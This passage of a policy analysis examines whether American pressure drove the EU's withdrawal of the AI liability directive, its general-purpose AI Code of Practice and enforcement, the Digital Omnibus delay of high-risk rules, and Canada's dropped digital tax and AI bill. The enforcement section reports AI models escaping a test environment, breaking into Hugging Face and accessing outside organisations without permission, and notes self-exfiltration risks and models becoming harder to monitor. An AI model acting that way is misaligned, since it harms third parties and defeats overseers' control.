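By the winter, the competitiveness agenda had made the directive expendable. The Commission needed to show that it was simplifying rules, and the proposal had little support in the Council and divided the Parliament. The speech at the Paris summit may not have determined even the timing of the withdrawal, because the Commission normally announces withdrawals in its annual work programme, which was due out that day anyway. At most, the mood in Paris helped Virkkunen win an argument that she might otherwise have won a year later.

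The Commission had time to change its mind. Šefčovič had said in February that Parliament and the Council could persuade it to keep a proposal, and Parliament's legal affairs committee demanded an explanation the same month, as Kroet (2025), in *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*, reported. On 16 July 2025 the Commission confirmed the withdrawals. Only 32 of the 37 appear in the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The equal treatment directive is not among them, but the AI directive is. If commissioners had acted in haste because of one speech, they could have quietly reversed the decision, as they apparently did for equal treatment. (American pressure had not gone away by July, so this tells against the speech as the cause more than against Washington.)

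If Harris had won, France would still have thought the directive unjustified, and the European People's Party would still have wanted fewer digital laws. The proposal would probably have failed anyway, though perhaps more slowly, remaining on the list of pending files while governments declined to discuss it.

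## The EU's general-purpose AI rules, which survived US pressure

On 10 July 2025, six days before it confirmed the withdrawal of the liability directive, the European Commission published the final Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. The rules that the Code explains took effect on 2 August, as scheduled in the AI Act, even though the US government had objected to the Code in writing that spring. These rules apply more directly to frontier developers than any other EU rules, and France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep binding duties of this kind out of the Act in 2023.

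### What the rules require

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it and have a policy for following EU copyright law. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as covering foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

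Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how soon a company must report an incident. The Code fills in these details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

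Independent experts wrote the Code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. A company preparing to release a new frontier model would go through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier calls for.
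2. It examines four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other systemic risks that its model might pose.
3. It tests the model and, with some exceptions, has independent outside evaluators test it too.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they aren't, it has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.
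5. It sends the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, a report justifying its decision by the time the model goes on the market.

After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Its security plans must protect against insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of its systems, and against outside attackers working in teams of about ten professionals with a budget of up to €1 million.

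These procedures are demanding, but the company decides which risks are acceptable. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, though it receives the report and can challenge it later. The public may see very little, since companies have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The American objections

The US demand is far better documented here than anything in the British case. On 25 April 2025, Bertuzzi and Whitford reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to say that the EU shouldn't adopt the Code in its current form. According to a person familiar with the letter, cited by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, the Mission called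 the Code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. The letter wasn't public, but a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received it.

This meets most of the standard that Simmons and colleagues set for coercion, because it is clear who applied the pressure, what they wanted and how they asked for it. But the letter had no known threat attached. Trump had threatened tariffs over EU digital rules, but Verdict's examples are privacy and data laws, not the general-purpose AI rules.

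American companies had objected earlier. Volpicelli and colleagues report that in February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it in its current form. He added that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what those companies experienced. The same month, a Google executive complained that the provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far. The government may well have been relaying the companies' complaints in its letter to Brussels, although nobody has shown that it was.

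Most of the companies still kept working on the Code. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) quotes an AI Office official who called them "very proactive" and said their attitude had not changed with the administration. The official had a reason to say so, since the Commission was hoping for their signatures, but most of them did sign. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers whose governments had fought binding rules on foundation models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

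### How the Code changed between drafts

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All three came out after the US election, the first by nine days, so the dates alone can't show whether the election affected the drafting. They are more useful for judging the American letter, which concerned the third draft and arrived before the final text.

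The clearest weakening came in the third draft, so the letter didn't cause it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) no longer contained key performance indicators, which would have made it easier to measure whether companies kept their commitments. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. LexisNexis describes a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results, which gave companies more choice of methods.

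The third draft also narrowed the list of risks. Fortune compared the drafts and found that the first had treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second dropped the word "disinformation" but still covered large-scale manipulation that threatened democratic values, such as election interference. Both required companies to consider large-scale discrimination. Under the third, companies "may choose to assess" risks to democratic processes and to rights such as non-discrimination.

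Of all the changes, this one looks most like anticipatory alignment. Vance had just attacked the EU in Paris for policing misinformation, and the drafters made the risks closest to that complaint optional. The third draft was also due in the week after the Paris summit but appeared three weeks later, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the drafters had already dropped disinformation from the list in December, when Biden was still president. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also warned that "significant updates will likely occur" before the third, and the drafters attributed their revisions to feedback from participants.

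Developers had good access to the drafters, including dedicated workshops offered by the Commission. Kroet reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, thought large technology companies had "structural advantages". The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity to take part. The drafters didn't say whose feedback had persuaded them to drop the performance indicators, though developers probably welcomed the change.

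In late March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had helped negotiate the Act objected in a letter to Virkkunen, writing that companies "must assess and mitigate" risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune that he thought there was American pressure and that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy Trump.

The lawmakers got part of what they wanted. The final text requires companies to draw on a list that includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes when they look for systemic risks. Companies can still conclude that none of these is a systemic risk for their model, but they can't rule out the four risks that everyone must examine. The requirement is weaker than in the first two drafts but stronger than in the third. This change is the easiest to trace to an objector, since the lawmakers asked for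 it and no American is known to have done so.

Google's two complaints mostly failed. The final Code includes outside evaluation, and Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that some industry bodies were still complaining about "burdensome" external risk assessments after it was published. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. A public call lasting 20 business days would count as a search, so the second exception could prove generous. On copyright, Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI Code of Practice* finds that the final text was stricter than the third draft, replacing promises of "best efforts" with unqualified commitments.

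Two changes did follow the American letter. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 to 10, but this is a poor measure of how demanding the Code is, because drafters can merge commitments without dropping the duties in them. The safety framework, model evaluations and outside testing all remained. The Code also missed its 2 May deadline by ten weeks, which the AI Office official attributed to requests for the Commission to extend the consultations. The US government may have made one of those requests, but the date on which the legal duties began didn't change.

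### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, six days after the Digital Omnibus came into force. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change this date. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

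The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information within about a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, while Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten requests on safety had gone to the companies with the most advanced models, and about twenty on copyright and training data had gone to others. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright group alone, but that may be the total for both groups. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

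In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the requests concerned these incidents. But Virkkunen's account suggests the first round was more general. She told Portuguese journalists in November that it had asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission did not ask OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents until 6 November.

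The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, the Code's reporting deadlines have a serious gap, because they start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

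It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The Code is clearer, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage risks during development, before a model goes on the market. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

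The AI Office also has few people for the job. The unit responsible had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen herself says the most advanced models are getting harder to evaluate. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models.

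As of early December 2026, no developer of a general-purpose model was known to have been fined. The latest enforcement step concerned apps that produce fake nude images and was reported on 2 December in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### How much the survival proves

The Commission went ahead with these rules despite a specific US government request about the Code. It also risked another dispute with Washington by fining Apple and Meta a combined €700 million in the week the letter became public. Britain's frontier bill, by contrast, stalled without any known American demand. If direct pressure were the main cause of the European retreats, one would expect the opposite.

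But the British bill was easier to abandon than duties in the AI Act. British ministers could simply leave their bill unpublished, while the Commission would have had to propose a new law and win majorities in the European Parliament and among the member states, many of which had spent years negotiating the old one. This explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The EU did go through that process to postpone the high-risk rules, and it could have delayed the enforcement powers in the same package. The Code wasn't a statute, so the Commission could also have let it slip past August 2025 or accepted a much thinner version.

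The rules were also easier to keep than one might think from the American letter. The Code largely turns the voluntary promises that many frontier companies had made in Seoul into a detailed procedure. Once nearly all of the large developers had signed, dropping it would have pleased Washington and Meta but done little for the rest. Virkkunen also had her own reason to keep the rules, because she had already argued for fully implementing the AI Act before adding to it. Her simplification agenda could therefore target an unfinished law and leave these rules alone.

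The EU could still turn out to be retreating quietly if it keeps the rules but never imposes a fine, to avoid a clash with Washington. Four months without a fine is too short a period to show this, because information requests are the normal first step and the AI Office has few staff. It will be easier to tell whether the lack of fines reflects a staff shortage or reluctance to enforce the rules once OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the November questions, particularly if their answers are poor and the Commission has to decide whether to open an investigation.

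## The Digital Omnibus and the delay of the EU's high-risk rules

Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Less than a week earlier, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws, postponed these rules. This is the largest retreat from the AI Act so far. European companies and governments had asked for a delay, and the Trump administration had meanwhile been threatening tariffs over European digital rules.

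### What the law changed

The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is put to certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring credit and policing, or if it helps keep a regulated product safe, for example in a medical device or a lift. Companies that develop either kind must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Omnibus moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

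The duties hardly changed, according to a National Law Review guide for companies. But some systems will escape them for much longer than the 16 or 12 months of delay. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. The original Act already had a grace period for existing systems, but the later deadline lets more systems qualify.

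Several smaller changes also eased the Act's requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support this. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes functions that only assist the user or improve performance, so fewer products will fall under the high-risk rules.

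The Omnibus made other parts of the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the developer has no adequate safeguards. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office authority over AI built into the largest online platforms, and over many applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

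The Omnibus did not change the dates or duties in the general-purpose AI rules, which matter more for frontier risk than the high-risk rules do. It made a procedural change, removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act.

### From the call for evidence to the law

The Commission announced a digital simplification package in February 2025, in the same work programme that withdrew the AI liability directive. It ran a four-week call for evidence from 16 September. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that most respondents supported simplification but disagreed about the high-risk rules. Several business groups wanted a new timetable, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for one. Small companies mostly asked for guidance and tools rather than changes to the law.

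The proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the delay to the availability of technical standards that companies would use to comply. The rules for listed uses would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that these standards or other suitable tools were available, and the rules for products twelve months after. If the Commission never confirmed this, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. For example, if the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 January 2027, a company selling software to sort job applications would have had to comply that July.

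The national governments and Parliament both dropped this mechanism and turned the two latest dates into fixed ones. This gave companies certainty, but the rules could no longer start early if the standards arrived sooner than expected.

On other points the governments were less willing than the Commission to loosen the Act. In January 2026 Cyprus, which chaired the Council, drafted a compromise that Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* presented as a check on the Commission's proposal. The governments' final position, which the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* describes, added the ban on abusive imagery. It also restored a duty the Commission had wanted to remove. Under this duty, a company that uses AI in one of the listed areas but decides its system isn't high-risk must still enter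 it in a public EU database.

Some governments would have preferred a narrower law. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland warned that new bans could push the whole package "ever closer to the start of August 2026". If negotiators had missed that date, the high-risk rules would have taken effect before anyone could postpone them.

The governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted a similar one on 26 March by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Support was lower in Parliament's final vote on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

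### Late standards and missing authorities

The official reason for the delay was that the EU had not finished preparing for its own rules. The Act states many duties in general terms, such as a developer's duty to use data of suitable quality and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Harmonised standards turn these into technical specifications, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law.

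In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 the European AI Forum (2025), which represents European AI companies, thought the standards were unlikely to be fully available in time.

Many national governments were late too, missing the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would supervise the rules. In Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the head of a trade association for testing companies explains that without these authorities, nobody could officially approve the independent bodies that have to assess certain high-risk systems. A manufacturer could therefore have been ready for an assessment that no one was entitled to carry out.

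None of this had much to do with US politics. The Commission set the standards timetable more than a year before the US election, and European governments were slow to set up authorities they had agreed to create.

The EU had also postponed rules for a similar reason before. In March 2023, while Biden was president, it gave makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028, instead of 2024, to meet a stricter law, largely because too few bodies were ready to certify the devices.

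Still, late standards made a delay convenient rather than unavoidable. Companies can comply with the Act without harmonised standards, though doing so is harder and riskier. The Commission could also have written its own common specifications, as the Act allows.

The late technical standards also can't explain the rest of the package. The Commission estimates, as Niestadt reports, that the amendments to the Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The new timetable accounts for €68–204 million of that, but the largest saving, €222.75 million, comes from softening the staff training duty, which doesn't depend on the standards. The Commission wanted to lighten the Act anyway, and the late standards were its strongest argument for the most visible change, the delay.

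### What European companies and governments asked for

On 3 July 2025 the chief executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking von der Leyen to pause the AI Act's high-risk and general-purpose AI rules for two years. The letter shows that large European companies already wanted a pause while the EU was still negotiating over trade with the United States that summer. It is not evidence that they persuaded the Commission, whose spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

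The refusal was firmer than the Commission's position. In June Virkkunen had declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready, and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause. On 16 September, the day the call for evidence opened, Draghi said the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. In October EU leaders asked for ambitious packages to simplify EU rules, including digital ones.

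Germany set out its views in a paper dated 23 October 2025. On 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, Germany and France jointly called for a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules. The Commission published its proposal the next day, so their public statement can't have caused it. The statement does show that the two largest member states supported a delay, which the Commission almost certainly knew already. For the listed uses, the Commission proposed a longer delay than they had requested, up to a maximum of 16 months.

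The summit makes it harder to see the French and German governments as carrying out an American request. Macron told the audience that Europe must not become a "vassal" in the digital rivalry between the United States and China (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025, *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*). Both governments presented lighter rules as a way to depend less on American technology.

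Industry demands continued after the proposal. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, wanted a fixed date instead of one tied to the standards, and asked the EU to pass the delay separately so that it would take effect in time. The European Round Table for Industry's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* says that a small company developing a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and €150,000 a year after that. These figures are upper limits from groups with an interest in lighter rules, although the groups attribute them to the Commission's analysis.

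### What Washington asked for

The Commission's change of position in 2025 is the best evidence from timing for American influence. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause on 4 July and proposed one on 19 November, and the American campaign against European digital rules intensified between those dates.

On 21 August the EU and the United States published a joint statement on trade, after negotiations in which the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. Both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which large online services would have paid to telecoms companies. So digital rules were part of the trade relationship. The statement contains no promise about the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that it had not put its digital laws up for negotiation. But "unjustified digital trade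 barriers" is vague enough that each side could later claim it covered almost anything.

Four days later Trump threatened substantial additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets regulations. Unlike Vance's speech in Paris and the American letter about the Code of Practice, this threat included an explicit penalty. Its main targets were the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which governs competition on large platforms. Trump didn't mention AI laws. A commissioner could reasonably have feared that he would add them, so the threat may have encouraged anticipatory alignment, but it isn't evidence that he demanded this delay.

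The most direct evidence came on 7 November, when the Financial Times quoted an unnamed senior EU official. According to *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025), the official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the AI Act and other digital rules, as part of the wider simplification effort. If that is accurate, the two sides discussed the Act before the Commission made its proposal. Nothing on record about the British frontier bill goes that far. But the official didn't say what the Americans had asked for, or whether the Commission changed anything as a result. "Engaging" could mean negotiating the text or explaining a decision that officials had already made.

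The draft the newspaper saw offered companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period. Twelve days later the Commission proposed a general postponement of up to 16 months. European governments and companies were also lobbying in those weeks, and nobody has published a record of who asked for the longer delay, so it is unclear whether the Americans were responsible for the change.

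Much other commentary asserts American influence without adding to this evidence. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* names the United States among the sources of pressure. PYMNTS reports that the administration used trade talks to press the Commission to remove rules it saw as too restrictive for American companies. Chambers' legal commentary, *What is the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package*, calls the effect on American trade relations and investment a major reason for the review. The European Disability Forum's briefing against the changes (EDF (2026)) mentions diplomatic pressure in the background. The pressure may well have existed, but none of these sources identifies an American request to postpone the high-risk rules.

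MacCarthy and Propp conclude that fear of falling behind explains the Omnibus better than Trump does. They point out that the Commission left the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act alone and launched new proceedings against American companies around the same time. On 5 December it fined Musk's platform X €120 million. The Commission would probably not have done this if it were giving in to Washington.

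Their argument is good evidence against a general surrender but weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the Commission could have made concessions on AI to defend the platform laws it cared about more. If it intended such a trade, it got little in return. On 24 November, five days after the proposal, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs depended on further changes to EU digital rules.

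### Whose demands the final terms met

The terms of the Omnibus help to distinguish American demands from European ones, though the two partly overlapped. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, is the clearest guide to what American technology companies wanted. It had also welcomed the end of the liability directive.

In January 2026, CCIA Europe (2026) asked for fixed dates and proposed the two that the final law contains. The association did not need special influence to get them, because they were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal and the BDI also wanted a fixed date.

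CCIA Europe's other requests mostly failed. On the day of the proposal, it welcomed the delay but complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. This was its most important request for frontier AI, since a higher threshold would probably have freed some models from the Act's extra safety duties, but the threshold is still 10^25 operations. When negotiators reached their deal in May, CCIA Europe (2026) called the postponement "the bare minimum" and regretted that the negotiators had rejected other simplifications.

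| Demand | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk rules | European and American companies; several European governments | Accepted |
| Set fixed dates for the delay | German industry; American technology companies | Accepted |
| Move AI in regulated products to sector laws | European industry | Accepted for machinery; limited relief elsewhere |
| End registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | The Commission; telecoms and technology companies | Rejected |
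| Allow existing generative AI systems a year to start marking their output | American technology companies | Rejected; they got four months |
| Pause the general-purpose AI rules | European chief executives | Not adopted |
| Raise the compute threshold for systemic risk | American technology companies; Draghi had made a similar complaint | Not adopted |

The EU made its largest concessions where it had failed to prepare its own rules, and much smaller ones where a rule was already working, even when European and American critics agreed. The results don't divide neatly into European successes and American failures. The European chief executives didn't get the pause they wanted in the general-purpose AI rules, and Draghi's complaint about the threshold didn't help the companies that shared it.

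The new ban on abusive imagery also fits poorly with an attempt to please Trump's circle. Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* connects it to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which had produced millions of sexualised images of women and minors. Parliament and the governments added a prohibition prompted by an American company's product to a package meant to lighten the Act. This suggests that American displeasure didn't determine what the package could include, although the ban had strong domestic support and so doesn't prove that they were indifferent to that displeasure.

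Critics in Europe thought that American companies had won anyway. Armangau quotes Agustín Reyna, the head of the consumer organisation BEUC, who called the original proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Large American companies do benefit from the delay, since they sell many high-risk systems in Europe. But European banks, manufacturers and software companies benefit too, and benefiting from the delay doesn't show that a company caused it.

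### Would the delay have happened without American pressure?

A delay can have several causes, each sufficient on its own. If the EU would have postponed the rules because of late standards alone, and also because of the competitiveness agenda alone, then the delay would still have happened if only one of them had been absent. The usual test of whether something would have happened without a given cause, applied mechanically, then implies that neither mattered. It is more useful to ask what each cause would have produced by itself.

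If late standards had been the only cause, the EU would probably have passed a short law that changed little besides the dates. Finland, which opposed additions that could slow the package down, seems to have wanted roughly that. The competitiveness agenda would have led to lighter paperwork and exemptions for medium-sized companies even if the standards had been on time, and perhaps to a delay as well, since the chief executives had asked for one and large member states were sympathetic. Together, these two causes explain nearly everything in the final law that made the Act less strict.

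American pressure alone would probably have produced a different package. The US government had sent a letter objecting to the Code of Practice, Trump had threatened countries over platform laws and digital taxes, and American companies wanted a higher compute threshold. The Omnibus conceded none of these points. The Commission had also let the general-purpose AI rules take effect in August 2025 despite the American letter, so it is doubtful that American pressure alone would have delayed the high-risk rules if the standards had been ready.

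The EU would very likely have postponed the high-risk rules even without American pressure. In the autumn of 2025, companies' duties were due to begin within a year, but important standards were missing and many national authorities were not yet in place. The Commission would have had to choose between a delay and a disorderly start no matter who was the American president.

It is less certain that the delay would have been as long, or that the Commission would have dropped its opposition to a pause so quickly. According to Cyprus Mail, the package was partly meant to head off criticism from large technology companies, as well as to cut red tape and improve competitiveness. The tariff threats probably made that criticism harder to ignore, and may have strengthened the officials who already wanted a longer postponement. In the spring of 2026, however, Parliament and the governments ruled out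 an earlier start, and they had their own reason, because European companies had asked for dates they could plan around.

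## Competition with China, and the comparison with Canada, Australia and South Korea

On the shared-pressure account, European governments loosened AI rules because of weak growth, scarce investment and competition with China. There is plenty of evidence for the first two in Britain, France and Brussels, but much less for competition with China. If these pressures were enough to cause a retreat, rich American allies outside Europe that faced them should have retreated too.

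### Which rival Europeans had in mind

Before Trump took office, European leaders mostly compared themselves with the United States. The joint paper of November 2023 named no rival in its "global race". When Macron complained about competitors that December, he included the United States and Britain as well as China. The French AI commission measured France's lag almost entirely against the United States, Draghi mostly did the same for Europe, and Kyle compared British businesses with American ones.

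The comparison continued after the inauguration, when Macron likened France's promised investment to Stargate. In November 2025 he warned that Europe could become a "vassal" in a contest between the United States and China, treating both as threats. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), the idea that other countries need "tech sovereignty" to avoid relying on American companies was prominent at the June 2026 G7 summit.

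Official silence about China is weak evidence, because naming a large trading partner as a threat strains diplomatic relations. Even Vance, who pressed the China argument hardest at the Paris summit, didn't name the country. A French official who wrote "global race" may well have been thinking of both China and the United States. But the French commission had no such reason to leave Chinese figures out of its tables of investment and market share, and it still chose American ones.

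Europeans probably didn't get their fear of losing to America from Washington. American officials argue that strict rules will help China win, and they have no reason to argue that strict European rules will help America win. If a European government had borrowed its case for lighter rules from the Trump administration, we would expect it to talk mainly about China.

So the shared-pressure account needs revising for Europe, where the main pressure was the fear of falling further behind the United States, and China was a secondary concern. This makes the account harder to separate from a competitive response to US deregulation, but the dates help distinguish the two. When the French and Draghi made their comparisons in 2023 and 2024, Biden's order on AI safety was still in force. They were worried about American advantages in capital, chips and market share, all of which Trump later inherited.

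### DeepSeek and the inauguration

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, is the strongest candidate for a sudden Chinese effect on European policy. The company released it on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Either event could explain any policy change between then and the Paris summit, and comparing January with February can't separate their effects.

Few of the relevant decisions were made in those weeks. France had objected to the AI liability directive by October 2024, and Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan a week before the release. The British government's wording about its frontier bill did become vaguer in those weeks, and DeepSeek could have contributed. But the Labour sources who explained the delay to the Guardian talked about Trump and keeping Britain attractive to AI companies. If a Chinese model had frightened ministers into dropping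 the bill, one of those sources would probably have mentioned it.

It also isn't obvious that R1 was a reason for lighter safety rules. It was some evidence that a company could get close to the leaders with fewer resources than people had assumed, which was encouraging for Mistral and a good argument for investing. But it wasn't evidence that regulation had held Europe back, and a government worried about misuse could see a capable model that anyone can download as a reason to regulate sooner. DeepSeek probably made European leaders more eager to announce investments, but there is little sign that it determined what happened to any particular rule.

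### A clear case of coercion

In June 2025 the Trump administration publicly forced Canada to drop its digital services tax. Canada had announced the tax in 2020 for large technology companies that earned revenue from Canadians but did not otherwise pay Canadian tax on it. Payments were due on 30 June 2025.

On Friday 27 June, Trump said he was ending all trade talks with Canada in retaliation for its digital services tax, and he threatened a further penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025). Late on Sunday, the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced that Canada would rescind the tax. The Canadian Press' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to resume negotiations with U.S* (2025) reports that the announcement followed a phone call between Trump and the prime minister, Mark Carney.

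The Canadian government was open about why it had given way. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) states that Canada was acting "in anticipation of" a trade deal. The rest of the release, reposted by a customs brokers' association, adds that the Canadian and US leaders had agreed to resume talks with the aim of a deal by 21 July, and that Canada would halt the tax collection due the day after the announcement (Department of Finance Canada, 2025).

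The Canadian case meets the standard that Simmons and colleagues set for coercion about as fully as any real case could. Trump named the policy he disliked and attached a penalty to it, Canada gave way within days, and its government cited the American negotiations. It also shows that the administration was willing to use trade to force a change in an ally's technology policy, which makes claims of American pressure over AI more believable in general.

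But the deadline forced both sides to act quickly and in the open. Canada would have started collecting money from American companies on the Monday. An unpassed AI bill has no such deadline, and ministers can drop it by doing nothing. Even where Washington did apply pressure over AI rules, there would therefore probably be less of a public record.

### Canada's AI bill

Canada lost its AI bill, without being threatened, six months before it gave up the tax. The bill, called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. Amendments the government proposed in November 2023 would have covered general-purpose models, with requirements for data, human oversight, and tests of whether a developer's safeguards worked. The Australian government listed the bill as still before the Canadian Parliament in September 2024, so it had been moving slowly well before the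 US election.

Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration. Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished bills. The US election was indirectly linked to this, because Trudeau's finance minister had resigned in December, partly over how to prepare for Trump's tariffs, and her departure hastened his. But that link was accidental and had nothing to do with AI policy.

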